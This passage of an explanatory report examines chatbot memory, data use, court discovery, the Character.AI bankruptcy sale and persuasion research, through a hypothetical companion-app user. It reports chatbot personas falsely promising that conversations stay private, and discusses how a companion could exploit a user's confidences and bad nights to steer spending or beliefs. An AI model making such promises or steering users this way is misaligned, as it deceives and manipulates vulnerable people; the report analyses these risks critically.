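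Users can also follow the obvious steps and still fail to delete what they meant to. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the conversation in place. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces mentions of a subject but doesn't delete their source. Anthropic's older system removed a deleted conversation from Claude's summary, but in the new one the related memory entries stay until the user deletes them separately. Replika advises users to delete memories "only when necessary", because its companion may otherwise lose track of details.

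### Conclusions that Maya never stated

So far, someone has typed every planted fact, but a language model can also infer things about the user that nobody typed. It can do this because it learns in training which statements tend to go together. For example, someone who asks about custody schedules is probably a separated parent, and a model can infer this without any instruction to profile the user.

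Some inferences end up in memory. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each ChatGPT memory entry with what the user had written. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as restating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14% as following logically from them, and 9% as having weak support or none. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. The paper also describes 84% of memories as directly grounded in the user's own text, but this test was lenient because it measured how many of an entry's words appeared anywhere in the user's history.

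Other inferences may exist only while the model writes a reply. If Maya's relapse, her debts and tonight's short messages are all in its input, the model can treat her as someone in crisis without saving that conclusion anywhere. None of these audits shows a provider analysing message timing separately from the chat, but their methods would not detect it.

Systems make such inferences, but it is much less clear how often the inferences are right. Dash and colleagues tested whether an entry followed from the user's messages, not whether it was true. A person asking for bands like Nirvana, for example, may be choosing a present for someone else. Zaman and Hoque examined what ChatGPT saved but did not check it against users' actual health. Jarin and colleagues asked only about facts they had planted. Researchers could adapt this method to measure accuracy by giving an invented user a trait,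 hinting at it in conversation without naming it, and then asking the product what it has inferred about the user.

The table below applies all this to Maya. The saved entries are invented, in the style of real ones that Dash and colleagues published.

| What Maya said or did | What the app might save | What it could infer | What she can view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said she is drinking again after four years sober | "User has relapsed after four years of sobriety" | She may hide this from people close to her | The entry, if the memory page lists it |
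| Said she can't pay down two credit cards | "User is worried about credit card debt" | She is short of money and may accept a bad loan | The entry, but not the inference |
| Asked how to explain two homes to a child | "User has a son and is going through a divorce" | She expects to share custody | The entry and the chat |
| Wrote after midnight most nights | Nothing | She sleeps badly or is alone at night | Her own messages |

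Suppose Maya deletes the message about her relapse. The saved entry may survive, because the system stores it separately. If she deletes the entry as well, a summary written while it existed may still describe her as struggling with alcohol. Her other messages, about hangovers or missed meetings, could lead the system to the same conclusion again. Dash and colleagues suggest that existing memories may also influence later ones, because they found that ChatGPT's entries shared more words with a user's history when the researchers counted memories from earlier conversations as part of that history. Maya has no way to search for everything that depended on the deleted message.

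Maya could avoid some of this by choosing her words. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a question so it no longer describes the person asking. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. Over 94% of the rewritten questions prevented a model from attributing the sensitive detail to the user, and the rewrites kept roughly the original meaning. This would work for a health question to an assistant, but it would not help Maya much with Theo, since she talks to him in order to say that the problem is hers.

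### The case for memory

Providers argue that memory makes their products more useful, and in many cases it does. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what to buy for an underwater camera. With memory, ChatGPT recommends parts that fit the photographer's equipment instead of giving a generic shopping list. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude accounting for a user's gluten allergy when it plans a week of meals. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* compares the result to working with a partner who is already up to speed.

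The argument is at least as strong for Maya. If Theo forgot about her relapse, he might suggest a glass of wine after a hard day. If he forgot about the divorce, she would have to explain it again each evening. Outdated information could also hurt her, for example if Theo kept asking about a husband who had left. OpenAI tests its memory on whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time. These tests support part of this argument, but they do not measure whether the system also keeps things the user would rather it forgot.

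Providers also point out that users are in control. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people turn memory off, and ChatGPT and Claude offer temporary chats that create no memories. Claude's memory settings list every topic it has saved, and Anthropic says users can read, edit or delete each one. The FORGETMENOT results give that claim some support, since Claude was the only product for which direct questions recovered no more facts than the memory page showed.

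These controls exist, but users have to manage them. Claude's memory for personal accounts and Gemini's use of past chats are both on by default. Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. OpenAI also reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. Users cannot count on noticing each time something is saved. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" notice did not always appear.

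Anthropic uses a more cautious default for the most personal subjects. Claude does not save information about topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, and once they do, a notice appears each time it saves some. It is meant never to save certain details, such as government ID numbers and criminal history. The opt-in default suits an assistant that people use mostly for work, because they lose little when it doesn't keep information about their health. A companion app with the same default would not keep most of what Maya talks to Theo about.

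## Who else can use or obtain what a user has confided?

Maya's account of her relapse can spread well beyond Theo's memory. The provider may train new models on it, let staff read it, or use it to choose which adverts she sees. Her husband's lawyer may demand it in the custody case, and a hacker may steal it. Companies' terms usually allow more uses of what users confide than anyone has shown the companies to make.

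### Training and staff review

When a provider trains a model on conversations, the model can memorise a distinctive passage and reproduce it for someone else.

All six romantic AI platforms that Zhan and colleagues studied allowed training on users' conversations by default. Replika, Nomi and Xingye offered no way to opt out. Users could opt out through a settings switch on Grok, by contacting the company on Zhumengdao, and by either method on Maoxiang.

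Opting out generally protects only later conversations. If Maya opts out after three months, she can't withdraw what a model has already learned from her chats. Zhan and colleagues also argue that the perpetual licences in some terms of service override the opt-outs. That seems too strong, because a company that trained on chats after promising not to would be breaking its own privacy policy, even if it held such a licence.

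Some companies also train their assistants on users' chats by default. *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a news report, describes how four large platforms answered questions from a Japanese government working group in 2026. Google trains on what users type and upload to Gemini unless they turn off an activity setting. Meta trains on conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. The assistant has no opt-out of its own, but Meta said users could object through its other tools.

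Employees may read conversations too. Replika, Nomi and Grok reserve the right to let "authorised personnel" see users' content, and Maoxiang may pass it to outside reviewers. Zhan and colleagues examined documents, so they could not tell how often anyone reads a romantic chat. OpenAI has said that its software scans ChatGPT for signs of danger and flags chats to human reviewers, who may alert the police.

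### Advertising

On 16 December 2025, Meta started using conversations with Meta AI to choose adverts. It had begun notifying users by email and in its apps that October. Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees adverts for hiking boots. MacRumors (2025) pointed out that users can refuse only by not using Meta AI, because Meta's settings let them change which adverts they see but not whether Meta draws on their chats.

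OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Its *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company selects them, and its *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, lists the conversations in which the company will not place them.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Adults in most regions | Adults on the Free and Go plans, where adverts are available |
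| What helps select adverts | Conversations with Meta AI | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if the user has personalisation and memory on |
| Sensitive topics | Meta does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show adverts | OpenAI does not place adverts in chats about matters such as health, grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT |
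| How to refuse | Stop using Meta AI | Turn off personalisation, or avoid adverts by paying for a higher plan or accepting lower usage limits |

Meta's list restricts which topics can influence an advert, wherever the advert appears. It would presumably cover Maya's drinking, as health, but it does not mention divorce or debt. OpenAI's list covers both, but it restricts where adverts appear. OpenAI does not say whether it also excludes sensitive memories when it selects adverts. If it uses them, a saved note about Maya's credit cards could influence the advert she sees under a recipe. OpenAI bans adverts for debt settlement but accepts some approved US advertisers of credit cards and personal loans. Its published rules leave open the possibility that ChatGPT uses a person's debts to select adverts, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

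A sensitive remark also does not always keep adverts out of a chat. OpenAI considers whether the sensitive subject is central to the discussion, so a passing reference may not be enough to prevent them. If Maya asked for an easy dinner because she was hungover, she might still see an advert.

OpenAI says advertisers never receive chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. But a person who clicks on an advert may reveal something, because the advertiser knows what kind of conversation the advert targeted.

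Google told the Japanese working group that it does not use Gemini conversations for targeted adverts. LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app Line and Yahoo Japan, said that it shows adverts matching what people type to its chatbot and that users cannot opt out. Google, LY Corporation, Meta and TikTok all said that they do not automatically delete a user's data when the user refuses its use for adverts, and that they may still use it for other purposes.

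### Trackers and other third parties

Apps often contain trackers, pieces of code that report users' activity to analytics or advertising companies. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) cites studies that place companion apps among the worst for tracking users and sharing data with advertisers. Even a tracker that shared none of Maya's messages and recorded only when she opened the app could reveal that she talks to a companion after midnight most nights.

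All six platforms in Zhan and colleagues' study acknowledge sharing data with third parties, but none gives detailed criteria for doing so. Nomi says only that it shares information as needed for "core functionality". Its terms also allow it to use users' content in a "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service, which could matter if the company failed. Grok's terms of service let it share content for "any purpose", which conflicts with its privacy policy.

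In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had not clearly told users what data it collected, why, or who received it.

Companies can also use these terms to defend themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had consented. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company argued that its terms and privacy policy tell users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". If courts accept that argument, Maya could lose a complaint about an unexpected disclosure because of a clause she never read.

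### Courts and police

Chats can become evidence in lawsuits that don't involve the people who wrote them. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the law firm Duane Morris, recounts that the court had changed course by October. In the meantime, users who deleted a chat could not count on OpenAI to erase it.

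Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer logs from December 2022 to November 2024. The logs exclude temporary, deleted and business (Enterprise) chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Wang rejected that proposal. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. One reason was that the other conversations could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: the small size of the sample, drawn from tens of billions of logs; the removal of identifying details; and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material.

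Removing names protects some users better than others. A request for a pasta recipe identifies nobody, but Maya's husband would recognise a chat like hers at once, because it would describe a custody dispute, a relapse after four sober years and two unpaid credit cards. Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thoroughly OpenAI de-identified the logs. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

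Maya has more reason to worry about her own custody case. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* warns that the other side in a divorce may seek chats from the user, the provider or both. When a teenager sued four social media companies, alleging that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health, the defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, including one in which he tried to understand a remark by his father. A Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Police and litigants probably obtained logs in more cases than that, because they don't have to present everything they obtain.

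The Post's companion article, *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, explains that in many of these cases the transcripts came from users' own devices. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars let police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him, and deleting the provider's copy would not have stopped them from finding this.

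Authorities can also seek a user's data from the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, though still very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In June 2026, prosecutors in *United States v. Kim* were defending a warrant served on OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts.

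### Why a chatbot is not a lawyer or a therapist

If Maya tells her lawyer that she is drinking, in order to get legal advice, her husband's side generally can't force either of them to reveal it. This protection, called privilege, also covers certain other confidential relationships, such as those with psychotherapists and spouses. It doesn't cover her sister, who could have to testify about what Maya told her. A chat with Theo is legally closer to a talk with her sister, but it also leaves a transcript.

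Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, explained why privilege did not cover conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out defence strategies, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording those exchanges from his home. Rakoff found that they failed the test for lawyer–client privilege for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
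- The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice in the sense the law requires, since his lawyers had not told him to consult it and Claude disclaims giving such advice.

Rakoff found the third point harder to decide than the others and suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had directed the client to use Claude. Heppner later shared the material with his lawyers, but that did not make it privileged.

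Lawfare argues that Rakoff's second reason gave the privacy policy too much weight, because lawyers can store privileged files with a cloud company without losing the privilege if the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The comparison is weaker when the company may train on the files as well as store them, as Anthropic's policy allowed.

Other courts have been more protective. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court treated consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute as privileged. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* discusses Rakoff's ruling alongside *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted "work product" (material prepared for litigation). Neither protective ruling would obviously help Maya, who talks to Theo because she is lonely, not to prepare for court.

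No ruling here decides whether talking with a companion could count as therapy. But Rakoff, quoting Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), wrote that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and is subject to discipline. Theo has no licence, so a claim of therapist privilege would probably fail for the same reason.

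### The case for an AI privilege

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects what people tell doctors and lawyers. He argued in 2025 that this protection is needed because people increasingly bring AI sensitive questions. The best argument for it is that people who fear exposure hold back, including some who turn to a chatbot because shame or cost keeps them from a professional. If Maya learned that her husband could obtain her chats, she might stop telling even Theo about the drinking.

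Robbins rejects this argument, calling an AI privilege "premature, unworkable, and inconsistent" with how privileges have developed. Privileges keep relevant evidence out of court, so the law grants them narrowly, to relationships that society has decided to protect. A privilege for chatbots would also be hard to limit, because people use the same assistant for confessions, spreadsheets and questions about whether deleted emails can be recovered, and a court would have to decide which of these deserved protection. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) describes legal commentary on *Heppner* as split.

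A privilege like the one in Altman's comparison with doctors could keep Maya's chats out of the custody case, but by itself it would not stop the provider from training on them or using them to select adverts. If courts continue to treat such uses as evidence that a chat was never confidential, a company that wants its users to have a privilege may have to stop some of these uses. A narrower law could protect only chats that the provider does not use for its own purposes, but it would still have to define which conversations qualify.

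### Breaches

In October 2024, the companion platform Muah.ai disclosed that a hacker had stolen what Browning calls a "massive" database of users' interactions with their companions. Many of the interactions were sexually explicit, and they included photos and voice chats. The platform's administrator reportedly blamed competitors.

Companies' policies make widely varying promises about security. Replika describes encrypted connections and limits on which staff can access data, and the three Chinese platforms in Zhan and colleagues' study describe encrypted storage. Nomi warns that transmissions "may be unencrypted", so anyone who intercepted an unencrypted one could read it. Zhan and colleagues did not test the systems these policies describe.

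For Maya, the theft of her chats could be worse than a court order to disclose them. A judge can limit who sees the chats and how they may be used, but a thief could publish them or threaten to send them to her husband. Turning off training or personalised adverts would not prevent this, because the provider would still hold the chats. Deleting old chats would reduce the amount a thief could take.

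## What happened to users' conversations when Character.AI went bankrupt?

A company that fails can sell its users' conversations along with its other property. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its app and users' chat histories up for auction. As of 5 December, the judge had not decided whether to allow the sale.

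Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Yet its app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing cited in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). At least seven families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to suicides or damaged users' mental health.

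Character Technologies filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep running under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it proposed to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. After such a sale, people with claims against the company can generally seek payment only from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. Disney had already offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but that licence excludes the app and the chat histories, so the company needed another buyer for them.

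### How bankruptcy law treats personal data

US bankruptcy law restricts a company from selling its customers' personal information only if the company told people about a policy against passing that information to outsiders, and the policy was in force on the day the bankruptcy began (*11 U.S.C. § 363 Use, Sale, Or Lease of Property*). Even then, the company can sell the data if it shows that the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after a hearing and a review by a consumer privacy ombudsman. The court can give that approval only if the sale would not violate other laws, according to the law firm Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026).

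The ombudsman is an independent adviser to the court, and the judge makes the decision. Under section 332 of the Code, which FindLaw reproduces, the ombudsman may speak at the hearing and can report on the company's privacy policy, how the sale would affect consumers' privacy, and how else it would harm or benefit them. The Code allows an appointment as late as seven days before the hearing, which leaves little time to investigate a database of intimate chats.

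Only the policy in effect on a single date counts legally, so a company that expects to fail can make a sale easier by adding a permission to its policy before that date. Users who confided under an earlier version may never notice the change.

### What users read about confidentiality

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, raised this problem in an objection on 27 October. It called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while "actively seeking to sell its assets". Smalley reports that the Trustee also quoted a chatbot's answer to a user asking whether conversations are private. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a similar promise that a "therapist" character made when two consumer groups tested it. The table shows these replies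 beside the policy.

| Where the statement appeared | What it told users |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply about privacy | "I won’t share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay" |
| A "therapist" character's reply in testing | "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." |
| The privacy policy, on selling data | "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" |
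| The privacy policy, on a sale of the company | The company may transfer personal information to the buyer |

The two parts of the policy are consistent if "sell" means trading data on its own, as a data broker does, and a transfer means handing it over with the business. Few users would draw that distinction, and the chatbots' replies give no indication of it.

The Trustee asked the company to put on record earlier versions of the policy, how it had told users about changes, and whether it had warned them that a sale or reorganisation could transfer their data. The July update changed little if earlier versions already allowed a transfer in a sale of the company. Otherwise, the company added that permission about three months before it needed it.

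### From the first objections to the auction

In mid-October, before the Trustee acted, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), he encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He approved the rules on 4 November, and the next day the company filed a template contract for buyers. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the states' nine conditions in the contract.

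On 14 November, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for everything outside the Disney licence. The LLC offered $10 million and agreed to assume some liabilities. The contract did not name the bidder's investors. Shannon accepted the LLC as the opening bidder on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. For nearly two weeks before that, users could not have found out who was bidding for their conversations.

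The court eventually ordered an ombudsman's review. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the review covers any sale involving chat data, user accounts, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, 15 days before the date then set for the sale hearing.

Two days later, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale itself. They claimed that it covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), those accounts contain sexual conversations, confidences about self-harm and eating disorders, and exchanges with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Each chat is linked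 to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged that user.

With the risk scores, the buyer would get the company's conclusions about its users as well as what they had typed. The states also complained that Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble without telling the court, the states or users. Bidders need such information to decide what a company is worth, but users could also have used it to decide whether to delete their accounts before the sale.

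Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. Shannon was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month.

### The company's case for the sale

The company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer. If the judge agrees, the sale is consistent with the policy and section 363 does not block it. The company's argument is fairly strong, because the version of the policy in force when it filed for bankruptcy provides for a sale of the business. The states reply that the same policy told users the company did not sell personal information, and that bankruptcy does not exempt it from other laws. Federal law, for example, requires a company to get verified consent from a parent before passing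 on the personal details of a child under 13.

The company also argues that the sale benefits users. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that users' information would move with the platform so that users could keep their characters and chat histories. It denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer".

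This argument deserves some weight. If Theo's provider failed and sold the app without its chats, Theo would have no record of Maya the next time she opened it. For the people in Chiu and Foote's study who most feared such a loss, that might be worse than a new owner having their chats.

But continuity cannot justify transferring every chat. The platform had 12 million monthly users worldwide, while the states count 21 million accounts in the United States. Even if every active user were American, with one account each, about nine million accounts would belong to people who had not used the app that month. The buyer does not need their conversations to keep the service running for everyone else. It could keep those chats sealed until the users return and agree to the transfer. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, went further, telling Smalley that the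 seller's customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer.

Continuity was an even weaker reason for transferring minors' chats, because Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. After the auction, the company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. That would meet one of the states' main demands, but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers the data of someone who confided at 15 and has since turned 18, or of a child who gave a false age. The company also did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the data it was holding back.

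Withholding a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. According to its documentation, the company trains its models on users' interactions, and the models are part of the sale. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained information. In a 2022 case, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built on data from children under 13. The comparison depends on whether Character.AI obtained its data unlawfully. Kentucky alleges in a separate suit that it did, but no court has found this.

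### What would bind the buyer

Saubestre and the states disagree about whether the buyer would have to follow Character.AI's old privacy policy. Saubestre said it would, though it could change its practices with users' consent and might offer them incentives to agree. The states read the proposed terms to mean that the buyer would not have to follow the policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to a related company or sell them on.

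The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November supports the states' concern. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Rijo describes how Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent and age checks, all of which expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no commitment about privacy after that date. The contract also sets conditions for the judge's order:

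- It must let the chats move without any further consent.
- It must clear the buyer of liability for "any user interactions" before the sale.
- It must not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted.

The final terms may differ, since the winning bid was worth more than three times the opening bid. If they stay the same, a judge who added strict privacy conditions would risk losing the buyer, although there is a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards". Users would be better protected if the judge wrote those standards into the order, so that a later owner could not quietly drop them.

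*The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes the conditions from the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000, as courts' continuing template for sales that would break a privacy policy. In essence, the seller may transfer customer data only together with the business, and only to a buyer in a related line of work that agrees to keep the old policy. Character.AI's sale meets the first condition. The buyer, a company newly formed by an investment firm, does not obviously meet the second, and in the November contract it had not agreed to keep the policy.

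Consumer protection law still applies in bankruptcy, and a judge can restrict the sale. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, therefore went too far in calling bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. But the objections came from public officials with lawyers, and individual users had little practical means of influencing the terms.

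### What a persona's promise is worth

The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe in March 2025 raised similar questions. Twenty-seven states worried about its customers and their genetic relatives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say*. California objected that the auction rules ignored customers' right to opt out of a sale of their data. Chats also expose people who never signed up, such as Maya's son and husband, whom she described in hers. But unlike 23andMe's customers, who knew they were sending a sample to a company, Character.AI's users were talking to characters, some of which promised to keep their secrets.

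A language model playing a therapist tends to produce what a therapist would say, including a promise of confidentiality, even if nobody at the company wrote or wanted that promise. The model has no control over what the company does with the transcript, so its reassurance is not evidence of what will happen to it. An honest reply would have to mention the company. The two quoted replies don't show how often Character.AI's chatbots made such promises or how many people believed them, but anyone who asks a chatbot whether a conversation is private is probably deciding what to tell it next.

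If Theo promised Maya that he would keep her drinking a secret, that promise might not help her much in a bankruptcy. Her lawyer could argue that a reply from the company's own product counts as a policy disclosed to her. The company would answer that a fictional character's line is not a policy. Even if Maya won that argument, section 363 would let a judge approve the sale after an ombudsman's review. She might instead claim that the promise deceived her, but she would be making that claim against a bankrupt company, and a contract like the one Smirks and Pangs signed would protect the new owner of her chats from the claim.

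## Does intimate knowledge let a system steer its user?

The company Maya signed up with, or one that bought her chats, could use them to influence what she pays, what she believes or how long she stays. The effect on price is the easiest to work out.

### What it is worth to know a user

Suppose half of a companion app's users value a monthly subscription at $10 and half value it at $15, and an extra subscriber costs the provider nothing. If the provider cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to set one price. At $15 only half subscribe, so it earns an average of $7.50 per user. At $10 everyone subscribes and it earns $10 per user, so it charges $10. The users who would have paid $15 each keep a surplus of $5, which averages $2.50 across all users.

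A provider that can tell users apart charges each one what the subscription is worth to them and earns $12.50 on average. The extra $2.50 is the surplus that users had kept, and the subscription is no better than before.

The provider can profit from guesses too. Suppose it guesses each user's type, is right with probability *a* for both types, and quotes $15 to those it thinks are keener and $10 to the rest. Half of all users get the higher price, and a share *a* of them pay it. Average earnings are 5 + 7.5*a* dollars per user, which exceeds $10 when more than two-thirds of the guesses are right. At 80% accuracy the provider earns $11 per user, and one user in ten goes without a subscription because the provider mistook them for the keener type. The accuracy of a system's inferences therefore matters to both sides, but none of the memory audits measured it.

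The example leaves out rivals. A competitor charging everyone $10 would win over the keener users, unless they would lose something by switching. Maya would lose three months of history with Theo, so her provider could charge somewhat more than a rival before she left. Personal prices can also help some people. If the keener users valued the subscription at $25, the most profitable single price would be $25, and the others would not subscribe. A provider that could tell users apart would also sell to the others, at $10.

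A user's valuation can also change over time, though the example treats it as fixed. Maya might value the subscription at $10 in an ordinary week and at $15 on the night after a call from her husband's lawyer. A provider that recognised such nights could make its offer then, without comparing her with anyone else. If Theo could persuade her to value the subscription more, the provider would be raising her valuation as well as detecting it.

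This arithmetic shows that providers have an incentive to set prices this way, but not that any of them do. Evidence about steering can be about a system's capability (what it can do when someone sets it up to influence people), its tendency (how it influences people when no one has asked it to) or commercial practice (what products do to their users). Most experiments on persuasion test capability.

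### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged ten-minute online debates for 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without the details. When GPT-4 did not have them, the odds were 22% higher than in that same comparison group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

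The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal details to humans without them, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The paper originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in the calculation. The corrected estimate is a 49% advantage for GPT-4 with the details, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the experiment cannot establish that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

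A much larger set of experiments suggests that such details add little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the minds of 76,977 UK adults on political issues. They personalised the arguments in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, in the model's instructions.
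- They trained models on conversations labelled with such opinions and nine demographic and political details.
- They used a second model, trained on the same information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. The average condition moved them by 9.4 points in total. The most effective instruction, which required no knowledge of the user, told the model to use plenty of facts and evidence. It added 2.3 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

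The two results are compatible, because the corrected debate study's range includes small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues give the better estimate for politics, but results elsewhere are mixed, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to traits such as personality, in marketing and health as well as politics. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a provider that acted on a mistaken inference about a user could have less influence than one that inferred nothing.

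People's reports about persuasion can also differ from their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes an advertising experiment that relied on self-reports. Models drew out personal information and then worked sponsored content into their replies, and 13% more participants reported being influenced than in a version without adverts. The experiment had no version that showed the same adverts but ignored the personal information, so the effect of using that information is unknown.

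### From one debate to a long relationship

Experiments on political persuasion usually give a model a few facts about a person and one conversation. A companion like Theo has months of Maya's confidences and can try again the next day. Her fear of losing custody is a much better guide than her age to which arguments would move her. Her circumstances also bear directly on whether she drinks tonight or keeps paying for an app, but have little to do with a topic like school uniforms. The experimenters chose the time of each conversation, while a companion could wait until Maya was having a bad evening.

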